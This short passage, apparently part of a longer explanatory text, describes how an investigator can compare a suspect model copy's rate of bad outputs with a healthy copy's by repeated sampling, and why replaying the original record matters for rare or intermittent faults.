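If the suspect copy is still running, the investigator can also send it the same tokens many times and compare its rate of bad outputs with the healthy copy's. With 100 answers from each, a rise from 1% to 10% would usually be visible. A rise from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000 is also tenfold, but 100 answers from each copy would probably include no bad ones. For such rare outputs, replaying the original record can provide evidence that repeated sampling can't, especially if the fault was intermittent and has since disappeared.
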